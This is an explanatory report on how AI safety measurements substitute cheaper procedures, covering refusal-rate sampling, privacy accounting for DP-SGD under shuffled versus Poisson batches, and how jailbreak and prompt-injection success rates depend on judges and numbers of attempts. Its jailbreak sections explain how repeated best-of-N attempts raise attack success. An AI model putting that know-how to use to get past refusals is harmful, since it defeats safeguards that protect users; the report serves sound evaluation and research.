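# Reporting which approximation an AI safety measurement actually used

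## What a safety measurement estimates and how a cheaper procedure can change it

An AI safety measurement is a result that researchers offer as evidence about a property of an AI system, such as how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, how much a trained model reveals about the people in its training data, or which internal components produce a certain behaviour. For many such properties, theory or long convention points to a proper measurement procedure, but it takes too many resources to run, so researchers use a less demanding one. Researchers in every empirical field do this, often without harm. The problem arises when they publish the substitute's result under the original procedure's name, or leave out the settings readers need to identify what produced it.

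Suppose a company wants to know its chatbot's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests the chatbot declines. The company cares about every harmful request users might send and every response the chatbot might give, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and comply the next time. An evaluator writes 50 prompts, collects one response to each, counts 43 refusals and reports a refusal rate of 86%.

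The *estimand* is the quantity the evaluator wants to measure, defined independently of how it is computed. Here it is the average chance of refusal over all those requests and responses. The *reference procedure* is the one that theory or convention justifies as measuring the estimand, even if it is impractical to run. It might involve drawing many thousands of real requests at random, sampling dozens of responses to each, and having a trained person read every response. The *surrogate procedure* is the cheaper one the evaluator runs instead, here 50 prompts with one response each. Many other procedures fall between the two, such as a thousand prompts with five responses each. This report uses *approximation tier*, a working term not found in the literature, for a procedure's place in a list ordered from the reference procedure down to the cheapest surrogate.

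Nobody can say what a procedure approximates until the estimand, the quantity to be estimated, is defined. *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates this with accuracy scores. A model's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may stand for its performance on exactly those questions or on the wider population of questions like them. The two readings call for different margins of error. NIST notes that, on one benchmark, some pairs of models may differ significantly under the first reading but not under the second.

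### Three effects of a substitution

A surrogate can add *sampling error*, the variation that comes from measuring only some of the possible prompts or responses. If the chatbot's true refusal rate is 80%, a random set of 50 prompts will usually give a figure between about 69% and 91%, while 5,000 prompts will usually give one between 79% and 81%. Taking only one response per prompt adds more noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B and found that a single response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Many of those mismatches cancel out in an overall rate, but they remain errors for an evaluator who wants to know which prompts the model fails to refuse.

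A cheaper procedure can also add *bias*, a systematic difference between its average result and the estimand. More samples do not remove it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of how often attacks on AI systems succeed, describes two systems that each comply with half of all harmful requests. The judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success, is right 80% of the time on both systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

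A surrogate can also change the estimand, the quantity being estimated. If a chatbot complies with a request 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts that try to get models past their refusals, generated 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified harmful requests. The researchers read the outputs themselves and judged that roughly 42% of the requests produced at least one success, although single responses had a low success rate. Whether to call such a gap bias or a changed estimand depends on the claim being made. In the chatbot example, 63% is correct as the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but far too high as the success rate of one attempt.

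Researchers usually attach a *confidence interval* to an estimate. A 95% interval is constructed so that, if someone repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the value that the procedure returns on average. If the procedure is biased, that value differs from the estimand, and a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number. *UniCode* (2025), a paper on testing models' reasoning about code, gives an example in which 6% of the test items are faulty. A model with a true accuracy of 80% that gets half of the faulty items right will score 78.2% on average. With 100 items, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the interval will usually contain the true value despite the 1.8-point bias. With 10,000 items, the margin is 0.8 points, and the interval will usually exclude the true value.

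Even a subtle flaw in sampling can bias an estimate. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) used a dataset in which users had scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100 for satisfaction, and sampled it with a slight preference for responses the users had rejected. At the smallest budget it describes, 5% of the data, the correlation between whether a response was selected and its score was only 0.029. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

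Even for sampling error, an interval covers only the variation that its formula models. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) fixed the prompts and made the models always choose the most probable next word, which should produce the same text every time, but only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly. The computer processes prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order of the arithmetic. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change one word and everything after it. Refusal verdicts flipped on 1.0% to 4.3% of the test cells. These flips nearly cancelled in the averages, but the study's interval could not account for them because it was computed by resampling the study's existing data.

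*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, typically reported as a single figure without a confidence interval.

### Why researchers substitute

The most obvious reason to use a cheaper procedure is money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on multi-step tasks, at about $40,000 for running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. Running each combination eight times, enough to give some indication of reliability, would cost roughly $320,000.

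Memory and hardware impose harder limits. Some methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data need a table with one entry for every pair of the model's parameters, which means 10<sup>18</sup> entries for a model with a billion parameters. In privacy-preserving training, the standard analysis assumes that each training example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes that scheme as challenging to implement at scale, and practitioners commonly shuffle the data instead. Vendors also restrict evaluators. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), several of OpenAI's reasoning models accept only one value of temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

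Sometimes a software default changes the procedure without anyone choosing to change it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CyberMetric, whose paper specifies random sampling at temperature 1.0. The released script sets no temperature, so it uses the default of whatever software serves the model, which in effect meant always taking the most probable word. For one model, the two configurations scored 40 percentage points apart, and 274 of the 500 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a similar default in a software package for evaluating models. Whenever a model's chat format was used, the package put each worked example in the prompt into a separate conversation turn, even though no option requesting this had been set.

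### Four degrees of disclosure

Readers are most likely to notice a substitution when researchers disclose it beside the result, where a distinct name can be enough. PaperBench, which tests whether an AI agent can replicate published research, has a cheaper variant called PaperBench Code-Dev that skips running the agent's code. Hugging Face reports that OpenAI built the variant because many groups cannot afford the full test. Readers are unlikely to mistake a Code-Dev score for a full PaperBench score. This report also uses the working term *tier statement* for a short line that would make the substitution similarly clear by naming the procedure, its settings and the evidence linking it to the reference procedure.

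Some papers disclose their approximations in an appendix. The limitations appendix of *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of the software that turns models into agents, states that the researchers ran each combination once because of cost. An appendix to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* records a cap of 200 tokens (word fragments) on responses in refusal tests. When someone copies the headline number from such a paper into another paper's table, readers of that table don't see these disclosures.

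Some settings are visible only in code. AthenaBench, for example, rescales one of its scores by 7.7, a constant that appears in a configuration file but not in the paper, so readers cannot reconstruct the metric from the paper alone. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks. The documentation matched the released materials on 28 of the 72 settings, left 36 undefined, and either conflicted with the materials or lacked matching code on the other 8.

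Berriche and colleagues had to choose other settings themselves because neither the documents nor the code specified them. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise found that definitions of attack success rates are frequently ambiguous and that the released code often omits the calculation.

Released code is weaker evidence than it looks because it may differ from the code the researchers ran. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) reports 20 inconsistencies between the published results and released materials of 13 software-engineering papers, 57% of those studied. In nine of the 20, the public materials differed from those used for the paper. All 13 papers had earned a conference badge for reusable materials. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real conflicts between papers and code. They give mundane explanations: one person writes the paper and another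 the code, a writer simplifies for readability, or a late change never reaches the manuscript.

Missing information is even harder to interpret, and the best evidence on this comes from medicine. In a randomised trial, concealment means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment...* covered 98 trials, of which 55% had not reported whether they used it. When contacted, 96% of those trials' authors said they had used it. Authors asked afterwards have some reason to give the reassuring answer, so it is useful to check documents written before the trial. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) checked the protocols of 96 trials whose published descriptions were unclear. The protocols showed adequate concealment in 15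 trials and inadequate concealment in one, while the other 80 remained unclear. Readers who assume that unreported concealment was not used would therefore often be wrong, but few documents confirm that it was used. Similarly, if an AI paper omits the number of responses per prompt, readers cannot infer that number from the omission.

### Evidence about the effect of a substitution

Replication, repeating a study from its published description, reveals many mismatches. Of the 92 in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's collection, 50 came from papers on attempts to reproduce earlier work. A failed replication does not by itself identify which setting was responsible, because the second team may have differed from the first in several at once. Even when a replication succeeds, both teams may have run the same surrogate and share its bias.

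An auditor checks a claim against documents, code or the system's behaviour. Berriche and colleagues' count of 72 settings is an audit of documents and code. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audits behaviour by comparing the privacy guarantees that developers report with how much the trained models leak. An audit can expose a false claim. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the claim may be true or the audit may have been too weak to catch the fault.

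The most direct evidence comes from running both procedures on the same objects. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* scored one small model's answers to school mathematics problems with two standard answer-extraction rules. The strict rule rejected answers with a dollar sign before the number. Accuracy was 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the flexible one, and since the text was identical, the rule accounts for the whole difference. Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring and separate it from re-generation, where changing a setting such as the prompt requires the model to produce new text. Re-generation isolates the effect of the change less cleanly, because the new text can also vary at random. The larger limitation is that running the reference procedure is usually practical only for small models or few items, so the size of the gap on a large model remains an extrapolation.

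Finally, researchers can vary all the defensible settings together and see how much the conclusion changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 yielded a conclusion, and two of those conclusions picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. Fixing the most influential setting reduced this only to 59.4%. Such a study can show that a conclusion depends on choices that papers may not report, but not which choice is correct, and it covers only the settings the researchers included. Mahale states that the study's confidence intervals hold only for the chosen grid of settings, which covered one model and one task.

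### The seven cases

The first case is the privacy guarantee that developers compute for one way of sampling training batches and report for another. The next two are attack success rates, which depend on the judge and the number of attempts, and safety tests that use fewer questions, one response per prompt or cut-off responses. Three more cases concern the inner workings of models. In one, researchers use gradients to estimate the effects of interventions on a model's components instead of intervening directly. Another is unreported settings in studies of circuits and of sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into simpler features. The third is influence functions, which estimate how training examples shaped a model and rely on an approximation to the Hessian, a very large matrix. The last case is the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained network's complexity that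 researchers estimate from small batches of data instead of the full set.

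## Privacy guarantees computed for one batch sampling method and trained with another

Developers who train a model on personal data sometimes publish epsilon, an upper bound on how much anyone could learn about a single record from the trained model. Epsilon depends on how the software picked the records for each training step. For years, many developers picked records one way but computed epsilon as if they had used another, because only the second method had a good formula. The mathematics is unusually clear, so researchers can often work out how far off the published epsilon was.

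### Epsilon, delta and private training

*Differential privacy* compares what a randomised procedure produces from two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) caps the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε and δ are both 0, the output doesn't depend on the record and reveals nothing about it. At ε = 1, the record can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times. In their survey *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) treat values around 10 as a practical compromise for large models, but concede that such a guarantee may seem dubious. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed the cap, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of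 training records.

The inequality has to hold for every possible dataset, even against an adversary who knows every record but one. A single counterexample, however contrived, therefore refutes a claimed epsilon.

The phrase "differ in one record" also needs a definition, because it can mean that one dataset has an extra record or that the two have different records in the same place. The studies of batch sampling below mostly use a third definition, *zero-out adjacency*, which replaces the record with a blank that has no effect on training. This keeps the datasets the same size, so different sampling methods can be compared.

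The standard method of private training is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it in 2016. Ordinary training takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for each (the direction in which to move the model's parameters to reduce the error on that record) and moves the parameters accordingly. DP-SGD limits each record's influence and then hides what remains:

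1. Pick a batch of records.
2. Compute the gradient of each record separately.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit C down to length C.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the intended batch size, update the parameters and start again.

The *noise multiplier* σ sets the strength of the noise relative to the most one record can contribute. A program called a privacy accountant takes σ, the number of steps and the sampling rate, and returns the epsilon that holds at a chosen delta.

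Much of the privacy comes from the first step, because an adversary who does not know which batches contained a record will find it harder to detect traces of that record. If each record enters a batch with probability q, a step that would be (ε, δ)-private for the records in the batch becomes roughly (qε, qδ)-private for the whole dataset, as long as ε is small. This effect, called *amplification by sampling*, makes ε and δ about ten thousand times smaller when q is one in ten thousand. It is the part of the calculation that depends on how the software forms its batches.

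### Two ways to form a batch

In *Poisson subsampling*, the software includes each record in each batch independently with probability q. Every step samples independently by the same rule, so a privacy accountant can analyse one step and then combine thousands of copies of it. Accountants for this scheme are accurate to several digits.

In *shuffling*, the software puts the whole dataset in random order and cuts it into batches of equal size. Every record appears exactly once in each pass through the data (an *epoch*). The steps depend on each other, since a record in the seventh batch cannot appear in the eighth. When Chua and colleagues studied the problem in 2024, the known formulas for shuffling were loose in the settings they examined and gave a benefit only when the noise was already strong.

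Shuffling suits training hardware and software much better than Poisson subsampling does. Poisson subsampling needs random access to the entire dataset, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. It also produces batches of varying size, but some software has to recompile whenever the batch size changes, and Google's TPU chips require every operation to have a fixed shape. Ordinary training pipelines already shuffle, so a developer can add clipping and noise without changing the data loading.

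The estimand is the smallest epsilon that holds, at the chosen delta, for the actual training run. The reference procedure is privacy accounting for the sampler that run used. The surrogate is accounting that assumes Poisson sampling, applied to a run that shuffled the data instead. Any error this causes is bias, so evaluating the formula more precisely does not remove it.

### How a stated assumption became a habit

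When the substitution began, Abadi and colleagues disclosed both the sampler they ran and the one their formula described. They wrote, in a passage that Chua and colleagues quote, that in practice they permuted the examples and cut them into groups for efficiency, but that "for ease of analysis" they assumed the examples were picked independently.

Later papers often adopted the practice without the explanation. Ponomareva and colleagues call it "common, though inaccurate" to train without Poisson subsampling but report the stronger guarantee it would give. They write that numerous papers did this, and they trace the inaccuracy to the experiments of 2016. Their survey gives no count, so it doesn't show what share of the literature did this. Some of them are specialists who build these systems, so their judgement is better evidence than an outsider's impression.

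In 2023, nobody had shown that the difference mattered. The survey called it plausible that shuffling amplifies privacy about as much as Poisson subsampling but listed the question as open, so a developer could reasonably have hoped that the shortcut was harmless. If there was a mismatch, the survey advised disclosing it and reporting a second epsilon computed without amplification, which is usually much worse but does not depend on the sampler.

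Two papers from 2022 differ in how they disclosed this substitution. De and colleagues, who trained image classifiers, stated that they shuffled the data but reported guarantees as though they had used Poisson subsampling. Li and colleagues, who trained language models, did not mention shuffling. Researchers who later audited both papers' settings found a standard data loader in the second team's code, which they describe as shuffling the dataset. This is evidence about the released code, but it doesn't prove what code ran during training.

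### How large the gap can be

Chua and colleagues compared the samplers on a simplified version of DP-SGD that publishes the noisy sum from every batch. The standard privacy analysis uses the same simplification. In their main example, the noise multiplier is 0.5, training takes 10,000 steps in a single epoch, and delta is one in a million.

| Batches formed by | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| Poisson subsampling, tightest accountant | below 1.96 |
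| Poisson subsampling, older accountant | below 3.43 |
| Shuffling | above 10.994 |
| Fixed order, no shuffling at all | about 10.997 |

An epsilon of 1.96 lets one record make an outcome about 7 times as likely, and an epsilon of 10.994 lets it make the outcome about 59,500 times as likely. Chua and colleagues also prove that shuffling is never worse than leaving the data in a fixed order, so the true value for shuffling lies between the last two figures in the table. In this example, shuffling gave almost no amplification, although the Poisson formula implied a large amount.

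The two Poisson figures are both valid upper limits for the same procedure, and they differ because the older accountant is less precise. A developer who reports 3.43 instead of 1.96 for a Poisson run understates the model's privacy, which is not dangerous, but reporting 1.96 for a shuffled run gives a false guarantee.

More noise lowers epsilon under both sampling methods, but the two values still differ. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 under Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 under shuffling. Delta can also differ. With a multiplier of 0.4 and epsilon fixed at 4, delta is below 0.000012 under Poisson subsampling and at least 0.226 under shuffling, which is far too large to be negligible.

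No single constant can correct the old numbers, because whether a published figure was too optimistic, and by how much, depends on the noise, the number of steps and the delta. Chua and colleagues prove that the order reverses at large enough epsilon, where shuffling needs a smaller delta than Poisson subsampling.

The leak comes from the other records. Suppose each record contributes a single number between −1 and 1, batches hold 100 records, and every record except the target contributes −1. Every batch without the target then sums to −100. The target's batch sums to −98 if the target contributes +1, and to −99 if the target is blank. The adversary sees these totals with noise added, but the target's batch still tends to stand out from the rest, and how far it stands out indicates whether the target was there. Chua and colleagues got their lower limit for shuffling from a test of this kind,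 based on whether the highest total exceeds a threshold.

In a fixed-size batch, the target displaces another record, so the batch contains one fewer of the other records, which helps an adversary work out which batches include the target. Under Poisson subsampling, the other records' presence is independent of the target's, so an adversary who knows exactly what they contributed still cannot tell from this which batches included the target.

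This proof covers only one epoch, and its worst case is a dataset in which all records but one are identical. That is enough to refute a claimed epsilon, because a differential privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset. The proof does not show how much information leaks from an ordinary model trained on ordinary data.

### Measuring the leak

Annamalai and colleagues studied that question experimentally in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. Their audit is a game between a challenger and an adversary. The adversary chooses a target record. The challenger secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to train with the target or with a blank in its place, then gives the adversary the outputs. The adversary guesses which one was used. After many rounds, the auditors calculate the false positive rate (how often the adversary guessed that the target was present when it was absent) and the false negative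 rate (how often the adversary guessed that it was absent when it was present).

Differential privacy limits how good any adversary can be at this game. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private, the share of targets that the adversary detects can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the false positive rate, plus δ. Turning the rule around gives a lower bound on epsilon:

ε ≥ ln((1 − false negative rate − δ) / false positive rate).

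The same formula holds with the two rates swapped, and the auditors take the larger result. Suppose an adversary raises a false alarm in 1% of rounds. If ε = 1, it could detect at most about 2.7% of the targets. If it detects 40%, ε must be at least ln(40), or about 3.7.

To allow for chance, Annamalai and colleagues used the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals in the formula instead of the observed rates. They also chose the adversary's decision threshold on the same rounds they scored. This is common in such audits, but it slightly overstates the adversary's success, and a strictly valid result would require choosing the threshold on a separate set of rounds.

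The auditors trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing, with enough noise to guarantee an epsilon of 1.0 under Poisson sampling. With shuffled batches of 100 records, the audit showed that epsilon was at least 3.46. For claimed epsilons of 2.0 and 4.0, the lower bounds were 4.66 and 5.78, which are smaller multiples of the claimed values. With batches of 1,000 and a claimed epsilon of 1.0, the lower bound was only 0.96, which does not contradict the claim.

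That last figure does not show that large batches are safe, because the audit may have been too weak. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that the ordinary records' gradients interfere with their test when batches are large, and think they might detect more with about a billion rounds than with the million they ran. A million rounds on this classifier took 17 hours on a cluster with four high-end graphics processors.

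The auditors next tested 101 combinations of noise level, step count and number of epochs from the two 2022 papers. They ran the simplified mechanism with these published settings and did not retrain the models. About two-thirds of the combinations had a substantial gap between the claimed and measured epsilon. The largest was for a language model with a claimed epsilon of 3.00, where the audit found at least 12.73, or 4.25 times the claim. At the other extreme, the claim for one image-classification setting was 6.24 and the measured bound was 6.39. The results show that the Poisson figure is not a valid guarantee for those settings, but not that anyone could extract that much from the models the two teams trained.

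The measured leakage depends greatly on what the adversary can do. In the clothing experiment, the adversary could see every update during training, insert a gradient for the target and insert one more gradient into each batch. In the tests of published settings, the adversary could choose every gradient. When the adversary could insert only the target's gradient, the measured leakage stayed below the level claimed under Poisson sampling in every setting, even though training had used shuffling. Most real attackers have less access than any of these adversaries. The damage is therefore to the guarantee, which developers advertise because it does not depend on guesses about the attacker.

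Real pipelines can give weaker privacy than a full shuffle. Large datasets are hard to shuffle completely, and Ponomareva and colleagues report that software often shuffles only within a small buffer. Annamalai and colleagues tested a buffer of 1,000 records in a dataset of 10,000. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, their audit found at least 0.29, compared with 0.09 for a full shuffle. Other software divides the data into batches before shuffling their order, so each batch always contains the same records. For this method the audit found an epsilon of at least 1.00, ten times the claim, against an adversary who could choose every gradient. A search of public code found 290 files that batch before shuffling and about 10,800 that use the usual order. Because the search covered non-private training code, it shows that the mistake is easy to make but not how often it affects private models.

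### Repairs to the sampler and the accounting

One repair is to make Poisson subsampling practical. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, a follow-up by the same seven researchers, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected one. If Poisson subsampling picks too few records, the software pads the batch with dummy records that carry no weight, and if it picks too many, the software drops the surplus, so every batch has the same size. This *truncated Poisson subsampling* departs slightly from the textbook scheme, but the researchers adjusted the privacy analysis to cover it, so the privacy guarantee they report applies to the procedure they ran. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (2025) has since refined that analysis.

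The follow-up also extended the lower bounds for shuffling to several epochs and compared the performance of models trained with each sampler. At the same noise level, the models performed about equally well. At the same privacy guarantee, shuffling did worse when the privacy requirement was strict, even though the researchers used their lower bounds for shuffling, which favor it. Developers who switch from shuffling to Poisson sampling therefore lose almost no model quality, and the guarantee they computed for Poisson sampling becomes accurate.

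Google has since done this at scale with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Its developers described it on release as the largest open-weight model of its kind. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training used truncated Poisson subsampling with an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences, over 100,000 steps. The team built the sampler into the data loader and found no significant slowdown, and padding made up less than 2% of a batch. All seven people who wrote the 2024 analyses are among the contributors. The noise multiplier was 0.61, close to the 0.5 in the example above, so if a run like this had used shuffling, a privacy guarantee computed for Poisson subsampling would probably have been badly wrong.

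The VaultGemma report contains everything needed for a two-line tier statement of its privacy guarantee: epsilon is at most 2.0 and delta at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per sequence of 1,024 tokens; training used truncated Poisson subsampling, and the accounting was done for that sampler under zero-out adjacency. The unit matters as much as the sampler, because the guarantee protects only one sequence, and the report warns that repeated sequences count as separate units. A person whose details appear in many documents therefore gets weaker protection than the epsilon suggests. The team also prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had produced some.

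Another fix is to train with a sampler that is close to shuffling and has its own privacy analysis. The *Balls-and-Bins* sampler puts each record in one randomly chosen batch, independently of the other records. *Random allocation* generalises this by assigning each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, describe such schemes as nearly as easy to implement as shuffling, with guarantees close to those of Poisson subsampling. They also show that in one epoch of shuffled training with M updates, a worst-case adversary gains a substantial advantage unless the noise multiplier is at least 1/√(2 ln M), which is about 0.23 for 10,000 updates. The same limit applies to Poisson subsampling up to a constant factor, so a better sampler makes the reported epsilon correct but does not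 remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy.

The practice seems to have continued. Ertan and van Dijk wrote in January 2026 that most practical implementations still shuffle and report Poisson figures, though they cite work from 2023 and 2024 for this and made no new count. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, from August 2026, also says that many large-scale implementations use shuffling. It reports tests of a defence that lowers the leakage an audit can detect, and on a set of handwritten digits the defence helped with both samplers. A comparison between two models trained with the same sampler can apparently hold even when each model's epsilon is wrong because it was computed for the other sampler.

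At least one software default has improved. Opacus, Meta's library for private training, now replaces the user's data loader with one that performs Poisson subsampling by default. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) discloses its sampling assumption in only two sentences, which name this default and state that all the guarantees assume it.

Buyers and regulators now have official guidance in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST's Special Publication 800-226, which became final in March 2025 after a draft in December 2023. It is meant to help people of all backgrounds judge what a claim of differential privacy does and does not promise, including claims about machine learning. It organises the relevant factors into a "differential privacy pyramid" and lists "privacy hazards", which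 are common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working systems. It does not certify products, so a reader of a privacy claim still has to ask which sampler was used in the privacy accounting and which was used in training.

Even when training uses the sampler assumed in the analysis, the privacy guarantee may not hold. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines the division by batch size at the end of each step, which the usual analysis leaves out. If the divisor depends on the number of records in the dataset, adding one record slightly changes how much the noise shrinks. The change is undetectable in any one parameter but can become detectable across very many. Audits of single training steps in four implementations, all on small datasets, found more leakage than the usual guarantee allows. This result depends on comparing datasets of different sizes.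 Under zero-out adjacency the sizes are equal, so dividing by the expected batch size reveals nothing. The paper also identifies three divisors in the history of Opacus: the actual batch size in version 0.13, the expected size from 0.14 to 1.4, and the expected size rounded down in 1.5. A paper that used Opacus therefore needs to give the version number to identify the procedure.

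## Jailbreak success rates under different judges and numbers of attempts

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, and they use these rates to rank attacks, defences and models. Unlike epsilon, "attack success rate" has several definitions, so two papers can each report theirs correctly while measuring different things.

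### What the rate counts

A *goal* is something the attacker wants from the model, usually written as a harmful request. For each of n goals, the attack makes up to K attempts, and each attempt produces a response. The judge J gives a response 1 if it counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't. An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts for each goal into one result. Under the most common rule, one success is enough:

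ASR = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>t ≤ K</sub> J(goal i, response t)

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this success rate is the share of goals on which an attack succeeds at least once, not the share of attempts that succeed. A goal counts in full even if the attack fails 99 times and succeeds once.

The estimand is the jailbreak success rate over the whole population of goals that matter, with success judged by correctly applying a written criterion. The reference procedure would draw goals at random from that population, allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make, and have experts check every response against the criterion. In practice, researchers use a ready-made list of requests, limit the number of attempts, and judge responses with a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

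The aggregation rule also varies between papers. These are the main versions that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish:

| Rule | What the rate reports |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Share of goals achieved with a single response |
| Any of K responses | Share of goals achieved at least once in K responses |
| Any version | Share of goals achieved by at least one version of the attack or one setting of the model |
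| Best single version | Success rate of whichever version did best across all the goals |

Suppose an attack has two versions, and each achieves a different 50 of the 100 goals. The best single version scores 50%, but the "any version" rate is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the label "Top-1" for both rules. If researchers pick the best version using the same goals they report, that version will also tend to do worse on new goals.

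### How attempts add up

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all K fail is (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>.

With p at 1%, this gives about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of unsuccessful responses as successful. If its errors are independent and it sees 50 responses per goal, it will count the attack as successful on about 39.5% of the goals even if every response was a failure. A judge that is accurate enough to measure a one-shot success rate can therefore be far too inaccurate to measure a best-of-50 rate.

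The formula fails when attempts depend on each other, as in attacks that revise each prompt based on the last response. It also fails when someone applies it to the average success rate over goals of unequal difficulty. If half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance, the average is 1%, but only 42% of goals will succeed within 90 attempts.

*Prompt injection* is an attack related to jailbreaking that hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rates for ten and 100 attempts are lower than the roughly 38% and 99% expected if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success.

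Applying the formula to each goal separately deals with unequal difficulty but introduces another error. A goal with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt will usually show no successes in 100 attempts, so the evaluator will estimate its chance as zero. But it has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this error with 159 requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. Predictions from 100 attempts per request missed the true rate at 1,000 attempts by 12 percentage points on average, and nearly all were too low.

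Their own method assumes that the chances of success across goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unachieved then falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. If n is the number of attempts tested and N is the larger number of interest,

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)<sup>α</sup>,

where α comes from fitting the curve to the observed successes. With α at 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the unachieved goals still unachieved. This cut the average error to 1.7 points. It makes a long test much cheaper to approximate, but the fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and request set.

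### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if it makes sense to compare their estimands, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. In their medical analogy, nobody would call a new drug better because its two-year survival rate was higher than an old drug's three-year rate, however many patients were in the trial.

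Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a rival based on gradient search. Huang's attack drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick one for the judge. The rival got one response per goal, at the end of a 500-step search. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have judged 392 of the 500 candidates from the gradient search. They don't claim that the rival would have beaten Huang's attack, only that the published numbers aren't enough to tell.

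They then reran the experiment with 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the sampling became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it also moved others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in a one-shot average, but the second greatly raises the any-of-49 rate because a small chance repeated 49 times becomes a large one. The 7B model showed this less clearly, since its one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

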